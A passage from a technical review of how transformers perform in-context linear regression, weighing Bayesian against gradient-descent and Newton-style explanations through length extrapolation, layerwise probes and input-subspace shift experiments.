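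The shape of the prior matters as well as its width. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, argue that heavy-tailed training distributions, in which extreme tasks are more common, help a network identify the right task when the test distribution shifts, but worsen generalisation when training data are limited. Bayesian inference would produce the benefit under shift, because a heavy-tailed prior shrinks extreme estimates less. With s = 1 and noise variance 0.25, a Gaussian prior of variance 1 reduces an OLS estimate of 10 to 8, while a Student's t prior with 3 degrees of freedom reduces it only to about 9.9.

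The local-approximation claim predicts the same benefit, because heavy-tailed training also includes more tasks with large weights. Measuring shrinkage could distinguish this claim from the Bayesian account. A Bayesian predictor with the heavy-tailed prior shrinks small estimates by a larger proportion than large ones. It does so even among tasks that are common in training, where a lack of coverage cannot explain the result.

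## Tests with contexts longer than those in training

A test can increase the number of examples in the prompt while keeping the task distribution, noise and label scale the same as in training. Least squares improves steadily with more examples. For standard normal inputs in d dimensions and noise variance σ², the expected squared error of the OLS weights after n examples is σ²d/(n − d − 1), provided n is larger than d + 1. In the 8-dimensional setting of Raventós and colleagues, this is about 0.29 at the training length of 16 examples and 0.04 at 64. Ridge does somewhat better at 16 and about the same at 64.

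The discrete-prior estimator stops improving on a new task once it has converged to the nearest task in its prior. With 1,024 tasks in the prior and 8 dimensions, its squared error typically stays above 2. A procedure with settings tuned to the training length improves for a while, but keeps a bias that extra examples cannot remove.

### One layer of linear attention

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2024), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, calculated this bias exactly for a network with a single layer of linear attention. Its training prompts had N examples and no label noise. They assumed unlimited training prompts and infinitely small training steps, and proved that training from a suitable random start reaches a global minimum of the loss. If the inputs have covariance matrix Λ, the trained network's prediction for a query x after M examples is

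x·Γ⁻¹(1/M) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, with Γ = (1 + 1/N)Λ + (tr Λ/N) I

where tr Λ is the sum of the diagonal entries of Λ. The sum over examples is the one from a single GD step, and Γ⁻¹ takes the place of the step size. The network averages over however many examples the prompt contains, but N is fixed in its weights.

When Λ is the identity, Γ⁻¹ just multiplies by a = N/(N + d + 1). A short calculation confirms that this is the best multiplier at the training length. The average of yᵢxᵢ equals Sw, where S = XᵀX/M. For standard normal inputs, the mean of S is I and the mean of S² is (1 + (d + 1)/M) I, so the expected squared error is

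‖w‖² [(1 − a)² + a²(d + 1)/M]

The first term is the bias, and the second comes from random variation in the example inputs. Setting the derivative to zero at M = N gives a = N/(N + d + 1).

With 20 dimensions and N = 40, the multiplier is 40/61, or about 0.66. The table uses the average squared length of w, which is 20, so a network that always predicted zero would have an error of 20.

| Examples in the test prompt | Layer trained at 40 examples | Layer retrained at the test length | OLS |
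|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.4 | 10.2 | 0 |
| 40 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 0 |
| 80 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 0 |
| 160 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| No limit | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the gap from OLS at 40 examples arises because a single layer of this kind cannot invert XᵀX, so it does badly even on prompts like those in training. The difference between the second and third columns is the error added by training at the wrong length, which grows from zero at 40 examples to 2.4 in the limit. Longer training prompts reduce it quickly, since the remaining error shrinks roughly as 1/N². Training at 80 examples would lower it to about 0.9.

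This network does not compute OLS, which is also the Bayesian answer for noiseless Gaussian tasks. The result fits the algorithmic account, because a single gradient descent step with a learned step size leaves exactly this bias.

*How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2024) analyses the same kind of layer with noisy labels. Noise changes the formula only by adding σ²/τ² to tr Λ, so noise of variance 0.25 would change the multiplier in the example from 40/61 to 40/61.25. The paper proves that the layer's error on new tasks is close to that of Bayes-optimal ridge regression, but only when the test prompt is about as long as the training prompts. The proof also requires that the signal not be much stronger than the noise, and in the example the signal is 80 times stronger.

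The error bound of Wu and colleagues has an additional term when test prompts differ in length from those in training. Their worked cases have shorter test prompts, but the formula also covers longer ones. As the test prompt grows without limit, the additional term approaches a positive constant, while the error of ridge regression goes to zero. So with enough noise, a one-step procedure can be hard to distinguish from a Bayesian predictor at the training length and differ noticeably only at other lengths.

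### Bayesian inference with the wrong number of examples

A network whose error levels off in longer contexts may still have been Bayesian at its training length. *Universal priors* (Cannella, Teh and colleagues, 2026) studied transformers without position encodings, which mark each item's place in a sequence, or a causal mask, which stops each position from attending to later ones. Such a network's output depends on the examples only through averages, so including every example twice does not change it. A Bayesian predictor would become more confident, because it would count twice as many observations.

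If the network computes the correct posterior at length N, then at length M it behaves as though each example's likelihood had been raised to the power N/M. All M examples together therefore count only as much as N examples would. Cannella and colleagues call this a fractional posterior.

For ridge regression, this amounts to replacing the penalty λ with λM/N. The penalty then grows with prompt length, so the shrinkage factor approaches 1/(1 + λ/N) instead of 1. With λ = 0.25, N = 40 and 20 dimensions, the remaining squared error is about 0.0008, roughly 3,000 times smaller than that of the single linear layer. The size of the remaining error is therefore more informative than the fact that it stops falling.

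Cannella and colleagues tested the idea on a different problem, estimating many unknown rates, each from a single random count. They trained networks on a small set of priors, for which they could compute the posterior exactly, and compared the networks' outputs on longer sequences with fractional posteriors of different powers. A power of about N/M matched best. This is direct evidence for a Bayesian account of behaviour beyond the training length, but it may not carry over to in-context regression. Regression transformers usually have a causal mask and train on every prompt length up to a maximum. The mask lets them track the number of examples, and training on varied lengths encourages them to do so.

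### Full transformers beyond their training length

Zhang and colleagues also trained GPT-2-style transformers on 20-dimensional tasks with up to 40, 70 or 100 examples per prompt, then tested them on prompts with up to 100 examples. Error spiked once a prompt was longer than those in training, whether the inputs had the same covariance in every prompt or a different one in each.

Neither OLS nor ridge predicts a spike, and GD should converge faster on longer prompts. With 20 dimensions, the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX is typically about 34 times the smallest for 40 examples but only about 7 times for 100, so the same number of steps gets closer to the solution. GD could overshoot if a network summed the examples' contributions without dividing by their number, but softmax attention makes this less likely because it takes weighted averages.

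The spike counts against every account that applies a fixed formula to all prompts, unless GPT-2's position vectors cause it, as Zhang and colleagues suspect. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position in the sequence, and training adjusts that vector only when a prompt reaches that position. A network trained on prompts of 40 examples therefore receives random, untrained vectors along with every later example. It might contain a perfect least-squares procedure and still fail, because these vectors corrupt the later examples before the procedure receives them.

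This problem can affect experiments even when the researchers didn't choose to use position encodings. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* that the software used by both Garg and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues automatically adds position encodings to GPT-2.

The 2024 re-examination of in-context linear functions by Naim and colleagues changed the range of the coefficients but did not test contexts longer than those in training. It reports errors averaged over positions 3 to 41 of its 41-point test prompts, so the errors do not show whether later examples helped. In the last layer of one 12-layer network, attention was spread almost evenly over nearly the whole prompt, which suggests that the network did not rely on just a few examples.

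### Removing or shifting the positions

The simplest remedy is to leave out position encodings. The causal mask still gives a transformer without them some information about order. Panwar and colleagues trained transformers with and without position encodings on prompts of up to 40 examples. Removing the encodings greatly improved predictions on longer prompts, both in ordinary linear regression and in a version where most weights are zero. It made almost no difference within the training length. This result makes overshooting gradient descent an unlikely explanation for the spike, since removing position encodings would not have stopped the overshoot.

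Liu and colleagues separated the effect of position from that of prompt length. They trained transformers on prompts with 1 to 44 examples to predict both the label and the standard deviation of its error, then tested them with up to 100 examples. One network had no position encodings and another had the usual ones. In two more, position numbers started from a random point in each training prompt, so training covered later positions without longer prompts.

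The network without positional encodings stayed close to the Bayes-optimal standard deviation beyond 44 examples, while the one with the usual encodings got much worse. Random starting points helped considerably at any position that training had covered, even when the prompt was longer than any in training. Unfamiliar positions therefore caused most of the failure in these experiments.

Success on these long prompts is weaker evidence for a particular estimator than it seems, because the correct answer barely changes as examples are added. For 8-dimensional tasks with noise variance 1, the ideal standard deviation falls from about 1.11 at 44 examples to 1.04 at 100, so a network that ignored every example after the 44th would be off by only 0.07 at 100. The same applies to noiseless regression, where further examples don't change OLS's predictions once there are as many examples as dimensions.

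A sharper test would use noisy labels and a training length not far above the number of dimensions. With 20 dimensions and noise variance 0.25, the squared error of OLS falls from 0.26 at 40 examples to 0.06 at 100. A network that ignored examples after the 40th would stay at 0.26. Its error should also be compared with that of a network trained on 100 examples, because length can affect error even without extrapolation. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact theory with equal training and test lengths, in which performance still changes non-monotonically as both grow.

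Liu and colleagues also trained on prompts of 45 to 100 examples and tested on shorter ones. Even without position encodings, the network predicted standard deviations poorly when given fewer than about 20 examples. Every training prompt included the early positions, so untrained positions cannot be the cause. Because the Bayesian formula works at any length, this failure is evidence that the network approximates it only near the training lengths. The single linear layer, with its multiplier of 40/61, also does poorly on short prompts. Its error on 10 examples is 20.4, slightly worse than always predicting zero.

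Studies of other tasks also suggest that positions cause much of the problem, but not all of it. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) reports that, across a set of reasoning-like tasks, transformers without positional encodings did better on longer sequences than those with any explicit encoding. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), where networks simulate simple state machines, randomly shifting the positions improved results on longer inputs, but neither this nor removing the encodings made them perfect.

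### Other designs

A test can also avoid the problem by staying within the training length and changing something that a predictor needs many examples to correct for. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on prompts of up to 100 examples with noise variances averaging about 1, then tested them with average noise standard deviations of about 0.5, 2 and 4. The Bayesian predictor started with the wrong expectation about the noise, but its estimates approached the correct value with more examples. The transformers' estimates differed clearly from the Bayesian ones when the noise was far from its training level, though less so when training had used 65,536 tasks instead of 4,096. The transformers had seen every position in training, so the result counts against the claim that they carry out Bayesian updating on every prompt.

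Relative encodings represent the distance between two items instead of their absolute positions. Panwar and colleagues mention two such schemes, rotary embeddings and ALiBi, but removed position encodings instead. Standard training already mixes prompt lengths, because the loss covers every position in the sequence. This teaches a network to handle prompts shorter than the maximum, but leaves positions beyond the maximum untrained unless the position numbers are also shifted.

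A looped transformer applies the same layers repeatedly, so researchers can give it more computation at test time. *Distance generalization in transformers* (2026) cites a proposal by Fan, Du and colleagues to use this design for longer sequences. The regression experiments above all used a fixed stack of layers. A looped version would still need suitable position encodings, but it would let researchers test the procedure claim directly. If each loop took one GD step with the 40/61 multiplier, the remaining error on a very long prompt would fall from 2.4 after one loop to 0.28 after two and 0.03 after three.

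## Tests of convergence across layers

An iterative procedure produces a series of estimates, each closer to the solution than the one before. If a transformer's layers carry out the steps of such a procedure, predictions extracted after each layer should improve at the same rate as the procedure's estimates. The claim that the final output is a posterior mean does not imply any particular pattern of improvement across layers, because a network could reach the Bayesian answer in its last layer even if earlier layers yield no usable prediction.

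The convergence rate depends on the conditioning of the inputs. The table gives the number of steps GD and iterative Newton need for the shrinkage factor in the weakest direction to reach 0.99. GD uses step size η = 1/s_max and Newton uses starting constant α = 1/s_max², where s_max is the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX.

| Condition number | GD steps | Newton steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44 | 9 |
| 100 | 459 | 16 |
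| 1,000 | 4,603 | 23 |

Each tenfold rise in the condition number multiplies GD's iteration count by ten and adds seven iterations to Newton's. With 20 standard normal examples in 20 dimensions, the condition number of XᵀX is typically in the thousands.

### One layer as one step

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention and compared it with one step of gradient descent (GD) with a tuned step size. The two had the same loss and nearly identical predictions. Averaging the trained weights with those of a hand-built GD layer left the loss unchanged. However, Fu and colleagues cite a later proof that one GD step is a lowest-loss solution for a single layer of this kind. The match therefore shows that training found the best function available to the layer, but it can't show that transformers tend to learn GD when they could learn other algorithms.

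With more layers, the trained networks did better than plain GD, and von Oswald and colleagues matched them with GD++, which also replaces each input x with (I − γXᵀX)x between steps, where γ is a small learned number. An eigenvalue s of XᵀX then becomes s(1 − γs)². With γ = 0.05, eigenvalues of 10 and 1 become 2.5 and 0.90, so the condition number falls from 10 to 2.8, making the problem easier for the next GD step.

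Repeating this transformation at every layer greatly speeds up convergence. Vladymyrov and colleagues found that the variant can mimic iterative Newton and converge as fast. So even in the simplified networks that gave rise to the GD hypothesis, describing a layer as a GD step is accurate for one layer but only loosely true for several.

### Networks of increasing depth

Akyürek and colleagues trained separate full transformers with between 1 and 16 layers on noiseless tasks, then compared each with standard predictors on prompts with fewer examples than dimensions. The one-layer model was closest to one GD step, although the fit was poor. Models with 2 to 4 layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with 8 or more matched OLS. Varying the hidden-state width produced a similar progression.

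Ridge is a surprising match for the middle group because the labels had no noise. The Bayesian answer was therefore OLS, and a network had no statistical reason to shrink its estimates. An iterative method that stops early would explain the shrinkage. In the earlier worked example, 15 steps of GD gave almost the same factors as ridge. The reference predictors included one-step GD but not multi-step GD, so a network that took a few GD steps could have matched ridge best.

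These networks were also trained independently, so the experiment shows what a network of a given depth computes by its final layer, which may differ from what a deeper network has computed at an intermediate layer.

Akyürek and colleagues used probes, small models trained to recover a chosen quantity from one network's hidden states. On 4-dimensional tasks, the probes could recover Xᵀy from around layer 7 and the OLS weights from around layer 12. This order is consistent with a computation that first gathers the data and then solves for the weights, but it doesn't identify the procedure, because GD, Newton and a direct ridge solution all use Xᵀy.

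### Matching layers to Newton iterations

Fu and colleagues tracked predictions through a single 12-layer network trained on noiseless 20-dimensional tasks with up to 40 examples. They froze its weights and trained a new linear readout on each layer's hidden states to predict the labels. The readouts' errors fell steadily with depth.

They then compared every layer with every number of steps of a candidate method, except for GD, where they tried one step and then multiples of 50. The table gives the best-matching step counts for three methods, with the cosine similarity of the prediction errors in brackets. Conjugate gradient chooses its search directions so that progress along one does not undo progress along another.

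| Layer | Newton | Conjugate gradient | GD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 (0.929) | 1 (0.937) | 1 (0.870) |
| 4 | 5 (0.923) | 2 (0.923) | 50 (0.831) |
| 5 | 8 (0.927) | 4 (0.930) | 50 (0.905) |
| 6 | 10 (0.954) | 7 (0.957) | 50 (0.946) |
| 7 | 14 (0.980) | about 15 (0.982) | about 200 (0.974) |
| 8 | about 17 (0.988) | about 29 (0.990) | 400 to 1,000 (0.982) |
| 9 | 20 (0.993) | 37 or more (0.994) | 900 or more (0.986) |

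From layer 3 to layer 9, the matching number of Newton iterations rises by about three per layer. It then levels off near 21, where both the network and Newton's method have reached the ordinary least squares solution. The matching number of gradient descent steps rises from 1 into the hundreds, and some single layers make as much progress as hundreds of steps. This is strong evidence against the idea that a full transformer performs one gradient descent step per layer.

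The case for Newton in particular is weaker. Conjugate gradient scores at least as high as Newton at every layer in the table, so the similarity scores don't favour Newton. The even spacing of Newton's step counts does favour it, but Fu and colleagues found similarly even spacing for BFGS, a method that estimates the inverse matrix from successive gradients. They therefore claim only that the network approximates some second-order method, meaning one that uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope.

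The transformer constructed in their proof needs k + 8 layers to run k Newton iterations, so a 12-layer network could run only four. The trained network does the equivalent of about 20, so it must be using a more compact computation than the one in the proof.

To test the effect of ill-conditioned inputs, Fu and colleagues drew inputs from a distribution with variance 100 in half of the directions and 1 in the others. They rotated these directions at random for each prompt so that the network could not learn one fixed correction. The transformer performed about as well as 21 iterations of Newton's method, the same number as before. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps, so a 12-layer network that took one gradient descent step per layer would have done very badly.

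Fu and colleagues drew training and test data from the same distribution, so the network had learned to handle these inputs. They could run a sharper test within one network by sorting the prompts of the original experiment by condition number and checking whether poorly conditioned prompts need a few more layers, as Newton's method would require, or many more.

They also trained a 10-layer LSTM, which reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary, on the same tasks. Its predictions did not improve with depth, and a readout from its first layer did as well as the whole network. Its errors were most similar to those of online GD, which updates on one example at a time, and it fitted recent examples better than early ones. So not every deep network improves across layers on this task, and refitting the readouts does not produce that improvement by itself.

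The other experiment is less favourable to the Newton interpretation. Fu and colleagues trained transformers on labels generated by small ReLU neural networks, and the transformers' error again fell much faster across layers than gradient descent's did across steps, even though inverting XᵀX does not solve that problem. Rapid improvement across layers may therefore be common in trained transformers whatever the task, and it is weak evidence for matrix inversion unless the individual predictions also match those of Newton's method.

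### Where the improvement stops

Newton and GD both keep improving until rounding error stops them. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* tested whether transformers do the same. It used noiseless problems with 20 examples in 5 dimensions and separately trained networks of up to 64 layers. At first, adding layers reduced the error faster than adding GD steps did, as Fu and colleagues would expect. The gains then shrank, and there was little difference between 32 and 64 layers. The transformers' best squared error was around 10⁻⁸, while GD run to convergence was almost a million times more accurate.

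The size of that final gap is an unfair measure of the failure because GD can run for any number of steps. Suppose the eigenvalues of XᵀX run from 1 to 25, as they did when the same study changed the label scale. With the best fixed step size, each GD step multiplies the squared error in the slowest directions by 0.85. Starting from an error of 1, GD needs about 200 steps to reach 10⁻¹⁴. After 64 steps, its error is still about 4 × 10⁻⁵, far higher than the 64-layer transformer's.

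The flattening of the error at 10⁻⁸ is the better evidence. Gradient descent would reduce its squared error by a factor of about 170 between steps 32 and 64, and Newton's method would reach the limit set by rounding well before step 32. Neither method stalls at 10⁻⁸, so the deepest networks were not running an exact version of either.

*Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* attributes the stall partly to softmax attention. GD and Newton both break down into three operations: moving numbers between positions, applying linear maps, and multiplying numbers. Small transformers trained on one operation at a time reached a squared error of 10⁻⁸ on the first two with two layers, but only 10⁻⁶ on multiplication with eight. The paper also proves that one layer of softmax attention with a single head cannot square its inputs exactly for all possible values,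 so it cannot multiply exactly either, since squaring is a special case of multiplication.

Approximate multiplication is much easier. Let softmax attention choose between two items with values 1 and −1 and scores εab and −εab, where a and b are the numbers to multiply and ε is a small constant. The output is tanh(εab), and dividing it by ε gives

ab × (1 − (εab)²/3 + …)

With ab = 1, the answer is 0.3% too small when ε = 0.1 and 0.003% too small when ε = 0.01. The relative error grows with the square of ab, so a circuit that is accurate on familiar values becomes inaccurate on large ones. This loss of accuracy resembles the failures on rescaled labels described earlier, though nobody has shown that trained networks multiply this way.

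The theorem thus rules out exact gradient descent or Newton's method in such a layer but not approximate versions, and Fu and colleagues claim only an approximate version. It also applies only to attention, while transformers also have feedforward layers, which can help with multiplication.

Training may limit precision as much as the architecture does. The same study built networks from polynomial operations, including linear attention, which can express GD exactly. Standard training still left them with a squared error of about 10⁻⁵, mainly because the gradients varied randomly from one training batch to the next. Once this variation was reduced, the networks learned the near-exact GD step described earlier from GD's own updates. They also learned up to four steps at once with an error of 10⁻¹⁰, but no network learned the whole algorithm from final answers alone. A network could therefore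 stall at 10⁻⁸ even if its architecture allows exact GD.

Ordinary training also puts little pressure on a network to converge further. Fu and colleagues suggest that convergence slows in the later layers of their model because the remaining error is already very small. With label noise of variance 0.25, reducing that error from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁴ would have no noticeable effect on the loss.

### Kernel regression and closed-form solutions

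Work from 2026 extends the layer-by-layer comparison to non-linear functions. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression*, trained 12-layer transformers on smooth random functions of five inputs. The standard solution is kernel ridge regression, which predicts with a weighted sum of the query's similarities to the examples. The weights w solve

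(K + λI)w = y

where K holds the similarities between examples. For the random functions in this experiment, with λ equal to the noise variance, the solution is also the Bayesian posterior mean.

Richardson iteration solves the equation (K + λI)w = y by repeatedly adding a fraction of the current error, y − (K + λI)w, to w. The preconditioned version first divides each row of the equation by the sum of the corresponding row of K. Softmax attention also divides its weights by their sum, so with suitable scores an attention layer computes the row-normalised similarities directly. Feedforward layers can approximate the remaining arithmetic. Yan and colleagues prove that a transformer built this way approaches the exact solution as layers are added.

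Yan and colleagues' trained networks also approached the exact solution with depth, and longer prompts needed more layers. But when they compared the layers with five different solvers, including plain Richardson, conjugate gradient and gradient descent, the late layers matched all five about equally well. Plain and preconditioned Richardson converged at almost the same rate, so step counts could not distinguish those two. They conclude that similarity "does not, by itself, identify the underlying iterative algorithm". Their construction uses 2L + 5 blocks for L iterations, so a 12-layer network would have room for only three iterations.

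One of their results bears on whether the networks stop before convergence. They varied the noise in the prompts and divided each network's error by that of exact kernel ridge regression at the training penalty. A network that computed the exact solution would have a ratio of 1 at every noise level, but the observed ratio was above 1 for nearly clean labels and below 1 for very noisy ones. Extra shrinkage would produce this pattern, because it increases error when labels are clean and reduces it when they are noisy. Yan and colleagues point out that stopping an iterative algorithm early causes such shrinkage, but a stored penalty slightly larger than the noise variance would also cause it.

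A network might also skip iteration altogether. With one input variable and an intercept, least squares has a simple formula,

ŷ = ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄)

where u is the query, x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the inputs and labels, V is the variance of the inputs and C is their covariance with the labels. The difficult part for attention is dividing by V. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, shows that layer normalisation can do it. This standard component divides a vector by the spread of its own entries. If the largest entries are V and −V, normalisation divides all the others by a multiple of V.

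Hagiwara trained ten two-layer networks on the least-squares answers and checked whether the normalisation factor followed 1/V from prompt to prompt. The correlation exceeded 0.9 in two of the ten runs, but it was only 0.51 in the most accurate run, so that network probably divides in some other way. A later version, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task*, uses a mask to keep the query out of the averages. Two of ten runs again exceeded 0.9, and one of them was the most accurate. Networks with the same design and training data can therefore learn different computations, so conclusions drawn from one trained network may not hold for others.

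The later paper also shows that the final error is weak evidence of which algorithm a network uses. The best network had a squared error of 0.000058, and four well-tuned GD steps had 0.000061. By Hagiwara's construction, two GD steps take three layers, so four would not fit into this network. That is a reasonable argument for the closed form, but a test with different inputs would be more direct. With one input variable there is a single eigenvalue, V, and it hardly varies between prompts, which is the easiest case for GD. Four GD steps tuned to V = 1 leave a fraction (1 − V)⁴ of the slope uncorrected. That fraction is below 1% for V between 0.7 and 1.3, but about a third at V = 0.25, where the closed form is still exact.

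### How much a match can show

Each layerwise comparison depends on how the researcher extracts a prediction. A refitted readout finds the best linear prediction that a layer's hidden states allow, which later layers may not use. It can also improve on the prediction a layer holds, for example by scaling up the result of a GD step that was far too small.

Yan and colleagues tested whether the improvement with depth comes from the network or from the refitted readouts. They applied readouts to a randomly initialised network, both with and without refitting them, and the similarity to the exact solution stayed near zero at every layer. They also applied the trained network's own output head to each layer. The resulting errors were noisier in the middle of the network but closely matched those from the refitted readouts by the end. The improvement therefore comes mainly from the network. The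 checks provide weaker evidence on whether an intermediate prediction is an actual step of a procedure, because the output head never received intermediate hidden states in training.

The free choice of step count also weakens the test, especially in the late layers, where every candidate has nearly converged. In similarity of implied weights, the last layer of Fu and colleagues' transformer was slightly closer to GD after more than a thousand steps (0.978) than to Newton's method (0.974), which means only that all three were close to OLS.

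The shrinkage factors suggest a test that doesn't depend on the step count. Take a layer's implied weights and compute the factor f along each eigenvector. While the individual steps are small,

- GD gives −ln(1 − f) ≈ kηs, which doubles when the eigenvalue s doubles;
- Newton gives −ln(1 − f) ≈ 2^j αs², which quadruples;
- ridge gives −ln(1 − f) = ln(1 + s/λ), which less than doubles.

The gradient descent prediction holds even if every layer has its own step size, because the sum of the step sizes replaces kη. A researcher could therefore compare two directions within one layer without first choosing k or j, provided the readout preserves the size of the estimate.

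### Is GD a limited network's version of Bayes?

Panwar and colleagues propose a hypothesis that would reconcile the GD results with a Bayesian account. Under this hypothesis, training pushes a network towards the posterior mean, but a small network can't compute it exactly, so GD appears as the best approximation its limited capacity allows. The results of Akyürek and colleagues fit this hypothesis, since their networks moved from something like a GD step towards the Bayesian answer as depth increased. The results of Fu and colleagues also fit, since their larger networks did much better than GD.

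Part of the hypothesis follows from the training loss, since a network that minimises it is as close to the posterior mean as its architecture permits. Tests are still needed to show whether that closest function is GD and whether training finds it.

Changing the prior would separate the capacity hypothesis from a built-in preference for GD. Suppose tasks have 20 dimensions, the weights have variance 1.9 in ten of them and 0.1 in the others, and there are 40 noiseless examples with standard normal inputs. Plain GD uses one step size for all directions, and its best single step recovers an average of 66% of each weight. The best single layer of linear attention would recover 78% of the weights in the high-variance directions and 17% in the rest, lowering the expected squared error of the weights from 6.9 to 5.1. The capacity hypothesis predicts these unequal percentages.

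A non-Gaussian prior gives a stronger test than unequal factors, which could still be explained as GD with a learned matrix in place of the step size. In Panwar and colleagues' mixture, where the first weight is 3 or −3, the Bayesian prediction is not linear in the labels, so no step matrix can reproduce it. If capacity is what limits a network, the predictions of shallow transformers trained on this mixture should become more non-linear in the labels as layers are added, approaching the Bayesian formula without first passing through OLS.

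A researcher could also measure the capacity limit directly by training a second network of the same size on the Bayesian predictions instead of on labels. If the second network came much closer to the posterior mean than the first, then the first also had the capacity to do so, and its resemblance to gradient descent would need another explanation.

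## Tests with unfamiliar input directions and adversarial examples

A Bayesian predictor for linear regression depends on the distribution of the training tasks but not on the distribution of the training inputs. It should therefore predict well on inputs in unfamiliar directions but fail on tasks outside the subspace that contained its training tasks. To test both cases, Hill and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers on noiseless prompts of 40 examples in 20 dimensions. In one version they confined the training inputs to a random 10-dimensional subspace, and in the other they confined the weight vectors to one.

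### Training inputs confined to a subspace

Trained only on inputs from A, the network predicted well on new prompts with inputs in A, but much worse when the inputs came from B or from the whole space. Neither training two or three times as long nor changing the weight decay made an appreciable difference.

OLS recovers the relevant part of w exactly after 10 examples with inputs in B, and all of w after 20 examples from the full space. Bayesian regression with the Gaussian prior from which Hill and colleagues drew w does the same, because the labels contain no noise. The transformer's failure is therefore evidence that neither formula describes its predictions on every prompt.

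Garg and colleagues had earlier shown that transformers could handle unusual inputs. Hill and colleagues suggest that the transformers succeeded because the shift was between the examples and the query within a single prompt, whereas in their own test the shift is between training and testing.

They also blended the two kinds of input, replacing every input x with

t x_A + (1 − t) x_B

where x_A and x_B are its components in the two subspaces and t runs from 1 (familiar) to 0 (unfamiliar). The error rose gradually as t fell. OLS would still have made no error at any t, given 40 examples.

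A gradual rise is what one would expect from a network that ignored the unfamiliar component and ran least squares on the rest. Hill and colleagues therefore added a control that projects the inputs onto A, keeps the original labels and applies OLS. The part of each label that comes from B then acts as noise with variance 10(1 − t)² on average. By the usual formula for the error of OLS, the control's squared error after n examples is

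10(1 − t)² × (1 + 10/(n − 11))

At n = 40 and t = 0.5, this is about 3.4. The transformer's errors did not match the control's, so it was not simply ignoring the input directions it had never seen.

The cause may be the first step of the computation, where a matrix turns each input's 20 coordinates into 256 internal ones. Under plain gradient descent, training on inputs in A leaves the part of this matrix that acts on B at its random starting values. Hill and colleagues used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each coordinate's update separately, so those values can drift, but not in a direction chosen to reduce error on B. The later layers could therefore contain a good least-squares procedure and still receive scrambled inputs, much as untrained position vectors can spoil predictions on a long prompt.

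To test this explanation, one could train the network on prompts that each draw their inputs from a different 10-dimensional subspace, so that training covers every direction. If the network then handled prompts from new subspaces, the earlier failure would have come from reading the inputs, not from the regression itself.

### Milder changes in the inputs

A procedure can also fail on unfamiliar inputs because its settings depend on the training inputs. Zhang and colleagues analysed a single layer of linear attention that takes one GD step with a learned matrix in place of the step size. They found that the layer tolerates several kinds of shift but not covariate shift, a change in the distribution of the prompt's inputs.

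Their formula for the trained layer shows why. In the earlier example, with 20 dimensions and 40 training examples, the matrix multiplies the estimate by 40/61. If the test inputs have variance c instead of 1, the weights estimated from a very long prompt are 40c/61 times the true weights. At c = 1, the squared error is 12% of the label variance. At c = 4, the multiplier is 2.6 and the squared error is 260% of the label variance, which is worse than predicting zero every time.

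The same formula applies when the training inputs are nearly confined to a subspace. Suppose they have variance 1 in the ten directions of A and almost none in B. The best matrix then multiplies the estimate in B by 40/10 = 4 to amplify the very weak signal there. On test inputs with variance 1 in B, the layer overestimates the weights there fourfold, and its squared error on a long prompt is nine times the variance of the labels. So a network running this kind of gradient descent would also fail Hill and colleagues' test. Their result refutes gradient descent with one fixed scalar step size small enough to converge, but not gradient descent with a matrix fitted to the training inputs.

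Zhang and colleagues then varied the input covariance across training prompts. The layer still reached the lowest loss it could, but remained brittle under mild shifts because one fixed matrix cannot suit every covariance. They found larger, non-linear transformers more robust. This result favours the view that the full network uses the prompt's own XᵀX, as OLS, ridge and iterative Newton all do, at least for changes milder than entirely new directions.

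### A signature of unfamiliar prompts

Hill and colleagues also looked for signs of the failure inside the network. For each prompt they collected the internal vectors at the input positions, just before the final readout, and found the directions in which these vectors were largest. On familiar prompts, two directions dominated and were almost the same from prompt to prompt. Hill and colleagues call this stable pair a spectral signature. On prompts with inputs in B, the leading directions varied, and the vectors were spread over more directions.

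To measure it, Hill and colleagues computed reference directions from 20 pooled prompts, then recorded how closely each new prompt's two leading directions matched them. They fitted a two-dimensional Gaussian to the pairs of similarities from familiar prompts and counted how many other prompts fell inside its 95% region. The table gives their averages over 20 repetitions.

| Network | Prompts with inputs in A | Prompts with inputs in B |
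|---|---|---|
| Trained on inputs in A | 94% | 19% |
| Trained on the full space | 91% | 93% |

The second row is a good control because it shows that the difference comes from training and not from anything peculiar about prompts from B.

The signature is also related to accuracy. A prompt's similarity to the reference directions has a correlation of −0.56 with its loss, which leaves about 69% of the variation in loss unexplained. The correlation is calculated across familiar and unfamiliar prompts together, and these groups differ in both similarity and loss, so it may be little help in predicting which prompts within either group the network gets wrong.

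The signature is limited evidence for choosing between the Bayesian and algorithmic accounts. It places the problem before the readout, which fits the idea that the network reads its inputs badly. But the readout turns each internal vector into a single number, so a few dominant directions are unsurprising whatever method produced that number. A network running OLS, ridge or a comparison with stored tasks could have the same two directions on familiar prompts.

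### Training tasks confined to a subspace

When the weight vectors lie in A and the inputs cover the whole space, the network is trained on every input direction. Hill and colleagues tested it on tasks in B, where it again did much worse than OLS. The Bayesian predictor should also fail on these tasks, and its error is easy to calculate.

Suppose the true w lies in B and has average squared length 10. The prior allows only weights in A, so the predictor fits the labels with a vector u in A. Let X_A and X_B be the coordinates of the example inputs in the two subspaces. The labels are X_B w. Since X_B is independent of X_A, the labels behave like pure noise of variance ‖w‖² when fitted with weights in A.

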